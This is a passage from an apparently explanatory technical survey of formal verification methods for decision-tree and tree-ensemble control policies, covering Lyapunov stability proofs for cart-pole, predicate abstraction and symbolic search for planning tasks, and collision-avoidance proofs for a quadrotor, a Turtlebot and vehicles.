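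The solver returned ρ = 3.75 in 3.9 seconds. According to Bastani and colleagues, the corresponding region contains every state in which all four variables are between −0.03 and 0.03. This box has about 13% of the volume of the usual starting range. For comparison, they also used a method that checks the Lyapunov conditions by enumerating states, which after more than ten minutes had verified a region with only 10⁻¹⁵ of the volume.

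The cart-pole dynamics are not polynomial, so the proof uses their degree-5 Taylor approximation. Because the equations are symmetric between left and right, the first omitted terms have degree 7, and they should be no larger than about a billionth for states in the box. However, Bastani and colleagues did not bound the approximation error over the whole region, which extends beyond the box. The proof also assumes that the controller reacts continuously. With a control period, the action is always slightly out of date, and the proof would have to show that V falls from one reading to the next.

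### When a run leaves the leaf

The optimisation considers only one of the two leaves. Bastani and colleagues take the leaf whose region contains the target, calculate a region of attraction Ũ for its linear function, and claim that the region of attraction for the whole tree is

U = Ũ ∩ R₀,

where R₀ is the leaf region. This does not follow. A run can start in both sets and still leave R₀ on its way to the target. The tree then switches to its other leaf, about which the calculation says nothing.

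This can happen in the pole example. Suppose the linear function applies only where θ > −0.014 and ω > −0.201, the leaf region that contains the upright state in the five-node tree. The start θ = −0.013, ω = −0.1 is inside this region, and the linear controller alone would bring the pole upright from there. But the pole is swinging left and would first reach θ = −0.0197. When it crosses the threshold at θ = −0.014, the other leaf takes over, and the pole falls if that leaf pushes the wrong way.

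A correct proof needs the whole set V(s) ≤ ρ to fit inside the leaf region. V falls as long as the run stays in the leaf, so the run cannot leave the set, and since the set is inside the leaf, it cannot leave the leaf either. The condition is easy to check. In the set sᵀPs ≤ ρ, the largest value of the variable sᵢ is √(ρ (P⁻¹)ᵢᵢ), where (P⁻¹)ᵢᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of the inverse of P. For every threshold at distance t from the target on variable i, the proof therefore requires

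ρ ≤ t² / (P⁻¹)ᵢᵢ.

In the example, the threshold on θ requires ρ ≤ 0.065 and the threshold on ω requires ρ ≤ 0.68, so the largest ρ that satisfies both is 0.065. The set V ≤ 0.065 extends only to 0.014 in θ and 0.062 in ω, so the tree's guaranteed region is small, although the linear controller alone works from any starting state. The starting state just described is outside this set, since V is about 0.25 there.

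The maximum force imposes a similar condition, because the action is linear only while it stays below that maximum. If u = kᵀs and the largest possible action is a_max, then ρ ≤ a_max² / (kᵀP⁻¹k) must hold. In the example, this allows ρ up to 35 and makes no difference.

Bastani and colleagues report neither P nor the tree's threshold, so readers cannot check whether ρ = 3.75 meets the condition. For the region to contain the claimed box, it must extend beyond 0.03 in every variable, so the tree's only threshold must be more than 0.03 from the target. This may well be true, since the teacher used the same linear function wherever no variable exceeded 0.05. The researchers suggest training trees to branch further from the target, which makes the guaranteed region larger. If the threshold is too close, a smaller ρ still gives a valid proof for a smaller region.

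Either way, the theorem is about one linear controller. The proof requires of the test node only that it not interfere with this controller, and it doesn't use the second leaf.

### Lyapunov functions for several leaves

To cover a larger region, a proof has to allow runs to pass from one leaf to another. Switching between two stable controllers can still drive a system away from its target, so showing that each leaf's linear controller is stable by itself is not enough. The simplest solution is to find a single function V that decreases under each leaf's dynamics within that leaf's region. For a tree with L leaves, V must satisfy L conditions, and often no quadratic function satisfies them all.

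A piecewise Lyapunov function is more flexible because it uses a separate formula Vⱼ for each leaf. In discrete time, the requirement is

Vⱼ(sₖ₊₁) < Vᵢ(sₖ) whenever sₖ is in Rᵢ and sₖ₊₁ is in Rⱼ.

This gives up to L² conditions, one for each pair of leaves, but many pairs can be skipped because the system cannot move from the first leaf to the second in a single step. Because the condition covers only one step, an SMT or MILP formula for it contains one copy of the tree and two copies of the state, however long the runs are.

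*Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) automates the search for a Lyapunov function V. The first step finds a quadratic or piecewise quadratic V that decreases at a finite set of sample states. The second step solves a mixed-integer problem to find a state where V does not decrease. If such a state exists, the method adds it to the samples and repeats both steps. If none exists, the proof is complete. The search ends after finitely many rounds if some suitable function remains suitable when its coefficients change slightly. When a tree with linear leaves controls a piecewise affine system, the closed loop is also piecewise affine, so the method should carry over.

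The closest published example to a tree controller may be *A Piecewise Learning Framework for Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2022), whose learned controller uses different formulas in different parts of the state space. A mixed-integer solver verified a Lyapunov function for this controller on a pendulum, and the resulting region of attraction was considerably larger than those obtained earlier with a neural Lyapunov function, a sum-of-squares method and LQR.

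Another approach suits systems that are nonlinear within each piece. Bobiti and Lazar (2016), in *Sampling-based verification of Lyapunov's inequality for piecewise continuous nonlinear systems*, check that V decreases at a sample point and use the continuity of the dynamics to extend the result to a box around it. If the margin of decrease is too small, they use smaller boxes. Leaf regions are also boxes, so the sampling boxes could be aligned exactly with the tree's thresholds.

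Methods for verifying the stability of neural networks have also improved since 2018, when Bastani and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, enumeration was the only one. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023) uses MILPs to prove that a system with a neural controller reaches a small ball around the target in finite time. It proves only this form of practical stability because its approximations are not exact enough at the target itself. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) relaxes the requirement that V fall at every step. It builds V by adding a neural network correction to the policy's value function, an estimate of future cost that reinforcement learning often produces anyway.

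No one appears to have applied a Lyapunov function that spans several leaves to a learned decision tree. Sadraddini and colleagues came close with their pendulum next to a wall. Their trees have constant leaves and cannot make the pendulum converge on their own. They only need to bring it into the box |θ| ≤ 0.05, |dθ/dt| ≤ 0.5, from which an LQR controller is known to bring it to rest.

Adding the LQR function to the tree as one more leaf, with this box as its region, would not give the same guarantee. A pendulum at the edge of the box and swinging outwards would leave it immediately, and the tree would switch back to a constant push. The combined controller must either keep using the LQR once it has switched to it, or use a leaf large enough to contain a set of the form V ≤ ρ that encloses the box.

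## Predicate abstraction and symbolic search for tree ensembles

The stability proofs apply to single-tree policies. Many learned policies are tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of several trees. Researchers in AI planning, the study of how programs choose sequences of actions, have developed two methods for proving that an ensemble never reaches an unsafe state, however long it runs. They have tested them mainly on block-stacking and logistics tasks whose variables are all whole numbers.

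### Overlapping leaves

In an ensemble, each leaf stores a list of scores, one for each action. The policy sends the state down every tree, adds up the lists at the leaves it reaches, and takes the action with the highest total. Schubert and Höller (2026), in *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*, give an example with three trees and two actions. In the state (4, 7, 2), the leaves contain

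(6, 1) + (5, 8) + (1, 5) = (12, 14),

so the policy takes the second action, although the first tree on its own strongly favours the first.

The action therefore depends on a combination of leaves, one from each tree. The states that reach a given combination still form a box, because the overlap of several boxes is a box, and the action is constant inside it. However, a tree with six levels of tests has up to 64 leaves, so 30 such trees have up to 64³⁰ combinations, or about 1.5 × 10⁵⁴. Most of these overlaps are empty, but the rest are often too numerous to list. A verifier can check a single tree leaf by leaf, but for an ensemble it needs a search that avoids listing every combination.

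### Planning tasks and their safety property

Planning tasks describe change with actions instead of differential equations. Each action has a guard, which is the condition for applying it, and an update, which gives the new values of the variables. For example, the action of storing a part might require a free rack and increase the number of occupied racks by one. An action can have several possible outcomes, and a proof has to cover all of them.

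The policy is safe if no run reaches an unsafe state before reaching the goal. Planning researchers call this a reach-avoid property, but it is weaker than the reach-avoid property defined at the start, because the policy does not have to reach the goal and can be safe even if it does nothing.

### Grouping states by predicates

Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann introduced policy predicate abstraction for neural networks in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2022). Jain, Cascioli and colleagues extended it to tree ensembles in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (2024). A predicate is a statement about the state that is either true or false, such as "x ≤ 2". Two states belong to the same group if every chosen predicate has the same truth value in both, so k predicates produce at most 2ᵏ groups. The verifier builds a graph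 whose nodes are these groups, with an edge from group A to group B if the policy can move from some state in A to some state in B.

For example, suppose a store has nine racks, and x is the number in use. At the start, x is at most 2, and the unsafe state is x = 9. The policy stores a part (x + 1) if x < 5, sends one to the factory (x − 1) if x is 5, 6 or 7, and stores a part if x = 8. The last rule leads to the unsafe state, but this may have gone unnoticed in training because the policy never reaches x = 8.

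The predicates x ≤ 2 and x = 9 divide the states into three groups: {0, 1, 2}, {3, …, 8} and {9}. The policy moves from 2 to 3 and from 8 to 9, so the graph has an edge from the first group to the second and another from the second to the third. The graph therefore contains a path from the start to the unsafe state.

This counterexample is spurious because a real run enters the middle group at 3 and never reaches 8. The verifier detects this when it searches for real states along the path, and then adds a predicate to separate states that were wrongly grouped together. Here the predicate x ≤ 5 works, splitting the middle group into {3, 4, 5} and {6, 7, 8}. From 3, 4 and 5, the policy moves to 4, 5 and 4, so no edge leaves {3, 4, 5} and the search never reaches the bad rule. This procedure, called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, ends when the graph has no unsafe path or when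 an unsafe path turns out to be real.

Classical predicate abstraction ignores the policy and adds an edge for every applicable action. It would be useless in this example because storing one part after another does actually fill all nine racks.

### Why the proof has no time limit

Suppose a real run s₀, s₁, …, sₙ leads from a starting state to an unsafe state. Each state belongs to exactly one group. Each step of the run is a real move between two groups, so the graph contains the corresponding edge. The graph therefore contains a path from a group with a starting state to a group with an unsafe state. If it contains no such path, no such run of any length exists.

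In the example, the search reaches only {0, 1, 2} and {3, 4, 5}. Together these groups form an inductive invariant, as the reachable sets of the five-node cart-pole tree did. The verifier found it using only single-step queries, without encoding a long run. In Blocksworld with four blocks, one of the tasks below, Schubert and Höller's search took about 165 steps to cover everything the policies could reach, and bounded model checking would need a copy of the whole ensemble for each step.

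*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) criticises the 2022 version of the method because users had to supply the predicates themselves. Refinement removes most of that work. The method still needs full access to the policy's internals and a formal model of the task, which the review also criticises. The review's objection that most of the optimisations work only for neural networks with ReLU neurons does not apply to tree ensembles.

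### Asking Veritas about one step

To decide whether to draw an edge from A to B, the verifier asks the following question for each action a and each of its possible outcomes:

is there a state s in A and a state s′ in B such that the action is applicable in s, its update leads from s to s′, and the policy chooses a in s?

An SMT or MILP solver could answer this, with the trees encoded leaf by leaf. Jain and colleagues instead use Veritas, a solver specifically for tree ensembles, which Devos, Meert and Davis (2020) introduced in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*. If T_a(s) is the total score of action a, Veritas looks for the state in a given box that maximises

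T_a(s) − (the highest T_b(s) of any other action b).

If the maximum is positive, the policy chooses action a somewhere in the box. Veritas starts with the whole box and narrows it until it overlaps only one leaf of each tree, which fixes the scores.

The formula compares action a with all its rivals at once. Comparing it with one rival at a time can give wrong answers, as Devos, Cascioli and Davis explain in *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles*. For example, a might beat b in some states and c in others without ever beating both in the same state.

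### A constraint made of trees

Veritas accepts only box constraints, which limit each variable separately. Checking an edge also involves constraints that link variables, such as s′ = s + 1. Jain and colleagues encode these as extra trees. If an input violates a constraint, the extra trees lower the score of action a so much that it cannot be the highest.

Their example is the constraint y − x = 3. The method lists every pair of values that violates it and builds one tree for each. For the pair x = 1, y = 3, the tree tests whether x is 1 and y is 3. If so, it outputs a penalty δ, and otherwise it outputs 0. The penalty is

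δ = (lowest possible total score) − (highest possible total score).

Suppose all total scores lie between 0 and 20, so δ = −20. Suppose also that in some state with x = 1 and y = 3, action a scores 14 and the only other action scores 12. The penalty reduces a's score to −6, so a loses. With x = 1 and y = 4, the constraint holds, no tree outputs a penalty, and a still wins by 14 to 12. Because an input can match at most one of the listed pairs, the total penalty for this constraint is always 0 or δ. Veritas therefore finds a winning state for the enlarged ensemble exactly when the original ensemble has one that satisfies the constraint.

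The drawback is the number of trees. If x ranges from 0 to 4 and y from 0 to 7, only five of the 40 pairs satisfy the constraint, so expressing it takes 35 trees. The number grows exponentially with the number of variables in the constraint. With ten values per variable, two variables have 100 combinations and six have a million. Jain and colleagues consider this acceptable because constraints in these tasks usually contain few variables. For example, an update that adds one to a counter links only the counter's old and new values.

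Real-valued variables have infinitely many values, so the method divides their ranges at the ensemble's own thresholds. For the constraint y − x = 1, thresholds at x = 1.3 and y = 2.4 give four cells. In the cell with x < 1.3 and y ≥ 2.4, the difference is always more than 1.1, so no point satisfies the constraint and the cell gets a penalty tree. Each of the other three cells contains points that satisfy the constraint. All points in a cell reach the same leaves, so if the policy chooses action a anywhere in one of these three cells, it also chooses a at a point that satisfies the constraint.

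This reasoning works for one constraint, but the paper's theorem incorrectly extends it to any number. A cell can contain a point that satisfies one constraint and a point that satisfies another, but no point that satisfies both. For instance, y − x = 1 and y − x = 0.5 contradict each other, yet both have solutions in the cell with x < 1.3 and y < 2.4. Veritas could then report a move that does not exist. The extra edge might cause a false alarm, but it cannot make an unsafe policy appear safe. Whole-number constraints do not have this problem because their penalty trees are exact.

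Some constraints are joined by "or", for example when an action has several guards and only one has to hold. With a separate query for each combination of alternatives, 20 conditions with two alternatives each would need 2²⁰ queries, or about a million. Jain and colleagues instead give each alternative an extra input variable that switches its penalty trees on or off. Another tree adds a penalty if all the alternatives of a condition are switched off. To avoid the penalties, Veritas has to find an input that leaves at least one alternative of each condition switched on and satisfies it, so a single query is enough.

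**Inapplicable actions.** A policy's highest-scoring action may be inapplicable. One remedy is a filter that makes the policy choose the highest-scoring applicable action. To verify a filtered policy, Jain and colleagues add penalty trees to every action, so that an action loses if its guards are false. If action *a* violates a constraint and all its rivals are inapplicable, the penalties could cancel out and *a* might be chosen by mistake. They therefore add a dummy action that always scores lower than any unpenalised action but that no penalised action can beat.

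### Blocksworld, Transport and Beluga

Jain and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of task with integer variables and on a wheeled robot. In Blocksworld, the policy rearranges stacks of blocks. It receives the variables that encode each action's cost in one version but not in another. In Transport, a truck delivers packages. Some policies also receive the number of packages to the left of the truck, which makes safe behaviour easier to learn.

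Beluga is based on a logistics problem at the aircraft manufacturer Airbus. Parts arrive on a transport plane and sit on racks until the factory needs them, possibly in a different order from their arrival. The proof has to cover every order of arrival and every sequence of factory requests. A state is unsafe if all the racks are full, which reflects a guideline to keep one rack free for parts that arrive off schedule.

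For each task, the researchers ran a teacher neural network from 5,000 random starting states, recorded its score for every action in the states it visited, and trained ensembles to reproduce these scores. They trained random forests, whose trees are fitted independently, and gradient-boosted ensembles, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. They varied the number of trees from 5 to 30 and the depth limit from 4 to 15. They then simulated every ensemble from 10,000 starting states, discarded those that reached an unsafe state, and kept the one with the highest reward, breaking ties in favor of smaller ensembles. They verified only policies that had passed this test, so unsurprisingly most turned out to be safe.

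Each verification run was limited to 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. Veritas was at least ten times as fast as Z3 and Gurobi on everything except the smallest Blocksworld tasks, where Gurobi was competitive. The method gave all three solvers the same queries, so the difference in speed comes from the solvers and how they represent the trees.

The ensembles chose the same action as their teachers in almost every state, with some exceptions in Beluga, and were usually much faster to verify. In several cases, verifying the ensemble took seconds, while verifying the teacher timed out after 12 hours. An ensemble took longer than its teacher only in Transport. The comparison used Marabou, a specialised solver, for the networks, so the trees' advantage is not due to verifying the networks with an unsuitable general-purpose solver.

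Besides tree ensembles, Scherer Putrich, Nico Bauerschmidt and colleagues (2026) studied another alternative to ordinary neural networks in *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning*. They replaced the neurons with true-or-false logical formulas. These policies were also much faster to verify than ordinary networks and often performed comparably.

The experiments also compared policy predicate abstraction with nuXmv, a general model checker with several verification methods. nuXmv's own version of predicate abstraction, which builds the same kind of graph, ran out of memory on every task. Its other methods did better, but policy predicate abstraction was still faster in Blocksworld and mostly faster in Transport. In Beluga and the version of Transport with the package count, the two were about equal for unfiltered policies, and some nuXmv methods were faster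 for filtered ones. No single nuXmv method was best throughout, so a user would have to try several.

Schubert and Höller later reran policy predicate abstraction on 30 of these ensembles, without the filter. It finished 26 within the same limits. Blocksworld policies took 2 to 7 seconds with four blocks and 19 seconds to 53 minutes with six. With eight blocks, it finished one policy of four, after more than three hours.

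### Storing sets as decision diagrams

Schubert and Höller's own method computes the exact set of states the policy can reach, without grouping states by predicates. It uses a data structure that can store very large sets compactly.

The method first writes every state as a row of bits. A variable with ten possible values, for example, needs four bits. A binary decision diagram represents a set of rows as a graph of yes-or-no tests on single bits, in a fixed order. The path a row follows through the graph ends at 1 if the row is in the set and at 0 otherwise. The diagram merges identical parts and leaves out tests that make no difference, so it can be far smaller than a list of the rows when the set is regular. For three bits a, b and c, the set "(a and b) or c" contains five of the eight possible rows, but its diagram has only three tests.

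The search begins with the set of starting states and repeats the following steps:

- If the current set contains an unsafe state, stop and report the policy as unsafe.
- Remove all goal states, because runs end there.
- For each action, take the states in which the policy chooses it and compute all their successors.

If the search finds nothing new, the policy is safe for all time. Because the sets are exact, the search produces no spurious counterexamples and requires no refinement.

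The algorithm as printed stops only when a set of states equals the previous one, so a policy that moves a block back and forth could make the sets alternate forever. Such searches normally avoid this by comparing each new set with all the states reached so far. The printed test cannot produce a false proof, because once two consecutive sets are equal, no new states can follow.

### Which action the ensemble chooses where

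The third step requires each action's policy region, the set of states in which the ensemble chooses that action. Schubert and Höller compute these regions in two ways.

The first method descends all the trees at once, tracking the box of states that reach the current nodes. It skips empty boxes and can stop before reaching the leaves if one action is already certain to win. In the paper's example, two trees remain and the first action leads 10 to −3. The second action can gain at most 7 points on the first in one tree and 5 in the other. That total of 12 is less than the 13-point lead, so the first action wins whichever leaves the states reach.

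A simpler test compares the lowest total the leader could still get with the highest its rival could get. It would not settle this case, because the leader's total could be as low as 10 and its rival's as high as 12, even though no combination of leaves produces both.

The second way turns each tree into an algebraic decision diagram, whose leaves hold lists of action scores instead of 0 or 1. Adding these diagrams gives the total scores for all states, and replacing each list with its highest-scoring action gives the policy regions. The intermediate diagrams can become too large for memory because they also cover states that the policy never reaches.

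The most successful version avoids this by working incrementally. In each step of the search, it simplifies every tree's diagram so that it is correct only for the states in the current set, before adding the diagrams together. The simplified diagrams may give wrong scores for other states, but the search does not use those scores.

The table gives run times in seconds for ten of the 30 policies, most of them difficult. A dash means the method exceeded 12 hours or 4 GB. "Regions first" is the fastest of the versions that compute the policy regions for all states before the search.

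| Policy | Trees | Depth limit | Predicate abstraction | Incremental diagrams | Regions first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 6 blocks, boosted, with costs | 20 | 8 | 3,153 | 138 | – |
| Blocksworld, 6 blocks, forest, with costs | 10 | 10 | 2,118 | 12 | 430 |
| Blocksworld, 8 blocks, boosted, with costs | 20 | 8 | – | – | – |
| Blocksworld, 8 blocks, forest, with costs | 5 | 6 | – | 10 | 8 |
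| Blocksworld, 8 blocks, boosted, without costs | 30 | 8 | 12,140 | 1,459 | – |
| Blocksworld, 8 blocks, forest, without costs | 30 | 15 | – | – | 4,339 |
| Transport, boosted | 10 | 4 | 1,075 | 2 | 3 |
| Transport, forest | 20 | 15 | – | – | 3,472 |
| Beluga, 5 parts, forest | 30 | 6 | 15 | under 1 | 210 |
| Beluga, 6 parts, forest | 20 | 6 | 26 | 4 | – |

The incremental version finished 27 of the 30 policies, one more than predicate abstraction. Its bigger advantage was speed, as predicate abstraction was faster in only two cases, both with four blocks, and by about one second. But the incremental version failed on two forests with trees up to 15 levels deep, which the first way of computing regions handled. Together, the decision-diagram methods finished 29 policies. They proved 28 safe and found that the boosted Transport policy can reach an unsafe state in one step. For the remaining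 policy, the search showed only that no run of up to 28 steps is unsafe.

### Safe policies that may do nothing

These proofs cover policies without the filter, which makes them weaker than they appear. If an unfiltered policy chooses an inapplicable action, the run ends and cannot become unsafe. A filtered policy would take its next-best applicable action and continue, possibly into an unsafe state. Whenever the unfiltered policy acts, the filtered policy takes the same action, so a proof for the filtered policy also covers the unfiltered one, but not the other way round.

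This may decide the outcome in Beluga, where the search ended after one step for five of the six policies. Those five cannot have completed the task in one step, because the search for the sixth, which had the same task as one of them, lasted 17 steps. They most likely chose an inapplicable action in every starting state, which would make the proof trivial. Jain and colleagues trained and selected the ensembles with the filter on, and a user would presumably run them that way too.

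Cascioli, Jain and colleagues (2025) give more informative Beluga proofs in *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, where they verified filtered policies after repairing them. On Beluga problems with four and five parts, the repaired policies reached the goal in all simulated runs. A verifier based on IC3, which builds an inductive invariant from many one-step queries, also proved them safe.

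Verification still often failed in the same experiments. All 21 policies started with 20 trees of depth 5, and 19 reached verification, where each attempt was limited to 12 hours. Predicate abstraction proved three of them safe, and the IC3 verifier proved another three safe. One was unsafe, in a task where no policy can be safe from every starting state. Verification ran out of time for nine policies and out of memory for the remaining three, all for control tasks with real-valued variables, such as an inverted pendulum. Schubert and Höller's method could not replace predicate abstraction for those three tasks, because it requires every variable to have finitely many values.

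## Collision avoidance for a quadrotor, a wheeled robot and vehicles

Robots and vehicles have real-valued states, and the property that matters most is usually that they do not hit anything. "Collision avoidance" can refer to any of three claims about a policy π:

- one decision: for every state s with a wall directly ahead, π(s) is not "forward";
- k steps: for every s₀ in Start and every t ≤ k, sₜ is not a collision;
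- all runs: for every s₀ in Start and every t ≥ 0, sₜ is not a collision.

The claim about one decision is the easiest to check because it concerns only the tree. For some machines, it is enough to rule out collisions in all runs. Suppose a robot moves forward one step at a time, stops after each step and turns on the spot. It can hit a wall only by moving forward when the wall is less than one step away. If the tree never outputs "forward" in such a state, the robot will never hit a wall.

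This argument fails for machines with momentum. A car travelling at 10 metres per second needs 6.25 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If it starts braking 5 metres from a wall, it hits the wall at about 4.5 metres per second, even though braking was the right decision at that point. The mistake came earlier, and finding it requires a model of how the car moves.

### A quadrotor in a corridor

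Schilling and colleagues proved in 2023 that a decision tree keeps a quadrotor, a helicopter with four rotors, inside a corridor until it reaches a goal area. This reach-avoid property has a limit of 30 control periods of 0.2 time units each. The state has six variables, three for position and three for velocity. The tree has a depth of 10 and 177 nodes, 89 of which are leaves. The leaves contain only eight different actions, each a combination of pitch (tilt forwards or backwards), roll (tilt sideways) and thrust.

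The equations for the velocities are

dvₓ/dt = 9.81 tan(pitch)

dv_y/dt = −9.81 tan(roll)

dv_z/dt = thrust − 9.81.

The tangents make the system look nonlinear, but they apply only to the action, which stays constant for a whole control period. Within each period, the quadrotor therefore moves with constant acceleration, for example

pₓ(t) = pₓ(0) + vₓ(0) t + ½ aₓ t².

A Taylor model can represent this motion exactly, apart from rounding. Nearly all the approximation error in the proof must therefore come from cutting sets at the tree's thresholds, which may explain why six state variables were manageable.

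Because acceleration is constant between readings, it also limits how far the quadrotor can cross a straight wall between two successive readings that are both on the safe side. This distance is at most aτ²/8, where a is the acceleration perpendicular to the wall, or about 0.005 units for a pitch of 0.1 radians and a wall perpendicular to the x-axis. A discrete-time safety proof for a slightly narrower corridor would therefore also prove continuous-time safety in the original one. A MILP could describe the motion from one reading to the next exactly, using one binary variable per leaf and period (2,670 for the whole flight), but no one appears to have tried this.

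Schilling and colleagues fitted the tree to 500 state-action pairs recorded from a neural network that Ivanov and colleagues had verified in 2019. To control the approximation error, Ivanov and colleagues had to divide the starting set into 16 parts. Each part took 10 to 59 minutes to verify, for a total of about 3.5 to 15 hours. For the tree, the verifier handled the whole starting set at once. Schilling and colleagues report a run time of 84 seconds in their table, averaged over ten runs, and 6.5 minutes in their text, both shorter than the time for the network's fastest part.

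The two times come from different verification programs, so the tree may not account for the whole difference. The controllers are also not equivalent, and the proof for one does not apply to the other.

The proof covers a small set of starting states, in which the quadrotor is at rest at a fixed height and only its two horizontal coordinates vary, each by up to 0.05 in either direction. The model lets the tree set the pitch and roll directly, while a real quadrotor needs time to tilt. The guarantee ends after 6 time units. Schilling and colleagues describe the policy as time-dependent, and the fixed-point check that extended their cart-pole proof to all time does not work for time-varying systems.

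### A wheeled robot with distance sensors

Turtlebot 3 is a small wheeled robot often used in experiments. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) studies neural networks that steer it to a target without a map. The robot's laser sensors measure the distance to obstacles in several directions, and it can turn left, turn right or move forward. Amir and colleagues checked single decisions, requiring that the network not choose a step forward that would hit an obstacle detected straight ahead or slightly to one side.

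Jain and colleagues extended this to whole runs in 2024. In their version, the robot starts K steps away from the nearest obstacle, and the verifier checks whether it ever drives into one. They used policy predicate abstraction, so a proof covers runs of any length, not just K steps.

The main difficulty was modelling the sensors. When the robot moves straight towards a wall, the reading of the forward sensor simply falls by the distance travelled. Turning is more complicated. A beam that meets a flat wall at an angle φ from the perpendicular gives the reading

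d / cos φ,

where d is the robot's distance from the wall. At a distance of 1 metre, the readings at 0°, 30° and 60° are 1.00, 1.15 and 2.00 metres. The same turn of 30° can therefore change a reading by 0.15 or 0.85 metres, and corners or several obstacles make the changes harder still to predict.

The planning language only allows updates that are linear or that set a variable to any value in a given interval, so Jain and colleagues over-approximated the sensor readings by giving each action several possible outcomes. A proof of safety therefore also holds for the real readings, but an unsafe run may rely on a sequence of readings that no real room could produce.

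This model was too loose to simulate, so the researchers could not train and select the tree ensembles on complete runs, as they had for the logistics tasks. Instead, they generated a million random sensor states, recorded the action a teacher network chose in each, and fitted random forests and boosted ensembles to these choices. They kept the ensembles that agreed with the teacher most often on 10,000 other states.

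Jain and colleagues used two of Amir and colleagues' networks as teachers, one that had passed the single-decision check and one that had failed it. For the policies based on the network that passed, verification took about the same time for every K. Jain and colleagues explain that the verifier always finds the same small reason for safety, however far away the obstacle is. The reason is probably the one given above for step-by-step robots, that a policy that never moves forward when an obstacle is directly ahead is safe from any starting distance.

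For the network that had failed the check, verification became harder as K increased, which makes sense because a counterexample has to include the whole approach to the wall. The two ensembles trained on this network were safe. They turn in the last step before the wall, where the network drives into it. Jain and colleagues call this a coincidence, since nothing in the training rewarded the ensembles for differing from the network. The forest was quick to verify at every distance, but the boosted ensemble took longer as K grew. Every method in the general model checker nuXmv ran out of time or memory on these tasks.

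As with the logistics tasks, proving that the robot is safe does not prove that it reaches its target. The researchers selected these ensembles for their agreement with the teacher on single states rather than their success in complete runs. Amir and colleagues treat endless loops as a separate property, because ruling them out requires analysing several decisions in a row, even for a network that passes every single-step check.

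A different model of the same robot avoids the sensor problem. *Case Study* (2024) describes a Turtlebot whose neural network receives the robot's position (x, y) and heading θ and outputs a speed v and a turning rate ω. The motion then follows

dx/dt = v cos θ, dy/dt = v sin θ, dθ/dt = ω.

In this study, a verifier runs while the robot drives and computes the robot's reachable set over a short time horizon. If this set touches an obstacle, a backup controller takes over and steers the robot around the obstacle at a safe distance. A false alarm only causes an unnecessary switch. However, the scheme requires the positions of the robot and the obstacles, and safety after a switch depends on the backup controller. The same scheme could work with a decision tree in place of the network.

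### Vehicle trees checked one decision at a time

For road vehicles, verification of trees has mostly covered only single outputs. In *Formal Verification of Random Forests in Safety-Critical Applications*, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2018) verified random forests that predict whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. The forests take six numbers as input, including the vehicles' relative position and how fast each one is turning. They trained the forests on 30,000 simulated cases and tested them on another 3,000.

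The VoRF tool goes through the combinations of leaves, one from each tree, and skips any whose leaves contradict each other. For example, no input can reach both a leaf that requires x ≤ 0 in one tree and a leaf that requires x > 5 in another. The trees have only six inputs and test the same variables repeatedly, so VoRF can skip most combinations. It checked local robustness to changes of less than 0.05 in each input.

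| Trees | Depth | Correct predictions | Robust test cases | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90.5% | 41.0% | 1 s |
| 25 | 10 | 90.0% | 50.3% | 449 s |
| 10 | 20 | 94.0% | 28.0% | 3 s |
| 25 | 20 | 94.5% | 29.6% | 5,499 s |

The deeper forests were more accurate but less robust. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani suspect that they had fitted the noise-free training data too closely.

The forests predict collisions but do not steer or brake. Even the best one was wrong in 5.5% of the test cases, and a robust prediction can still be wrong. A proof that such a forest prevents collisions would have to include whatever reacts to its warnings and show that every warning comes early enough for the vehicle to stop or swerve. The researchers left control applications to future work. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019), which presents a later version of the tool,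 proposes using the tool's results as evidence within a wider safety argument. Someone then has to show separately that the verified property of the outputs makes the whole system safe.

In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained trees that control a vehicle. Each leaf of these "interpretable continuous control trees" contains a linear function of the inputs, which gives an acceleration or a steering angle. A shorter account by Paleja, Niu and colleagues, *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Continuous Control*, reports results for four simulated driving tasks with trees of only 16 leaves. The longer paper adds tests with 14 small robot cars and simulations of two American highways.

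Paleja and colleagues state that engineers can verify these trees in linear time, meaning that the time grows in proportion to the number of nodes multiplied by the number of inputs. Their example is the requirement that the car never accelerates at more than 5 metres per second squared when a person is within 5 metres. To check it, a program goes through all the leaf regions that contain such states and finds the highest acceleration in each. This is easy because a linear function reaches its maximum over a box at a corner. For instance, if a leaf contains

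acceleration = 0.2 × distance − 0.1 × speed,

with a distance between 0 and 5 and a speed between 0 and 20, the maximum is 1.0, at distance 5 and speed 0.

They also adapt the single-pass robustness check for decision trees to find the smallest input change that moves the output outside a permitted range. The printed formula mistakenly measures the distance to a leaf region by the smallest gap in any variable instead of the largest. In the five-node cart-pole tree, it would put every state at distance zero from the region θ ≤ −0.014, because that region places no limit on ω. The corrected formula is just as fast to compute, so the mistake does not affect the linear-time claim.

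However, the claim covers only one decision, and a car can satisfy the example requirement and still hit the person. A car that starts from rest 5 metres away and accelerates at exactly 5 metres per second squared reaches the person after 1.4 seconds at about 25 kilometres per hour. A stricter limit would rule out this case, but it would not prevent a collision if the car were already travelling too fast to stop. A closed-loop proof would need equations for the car's motion, the range of the person's possible movements, and a check of every later decision.

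This makes verification much harder. Vinzent and colleagues note that, for neural networks, the number of states grows explosively and even a single decision is difficult to analyse. A tree's individual decisions are easy to analyse, so most of the remaining difficulty comes from the closed loop.

### Closed-loop proofs for cars and aircraft

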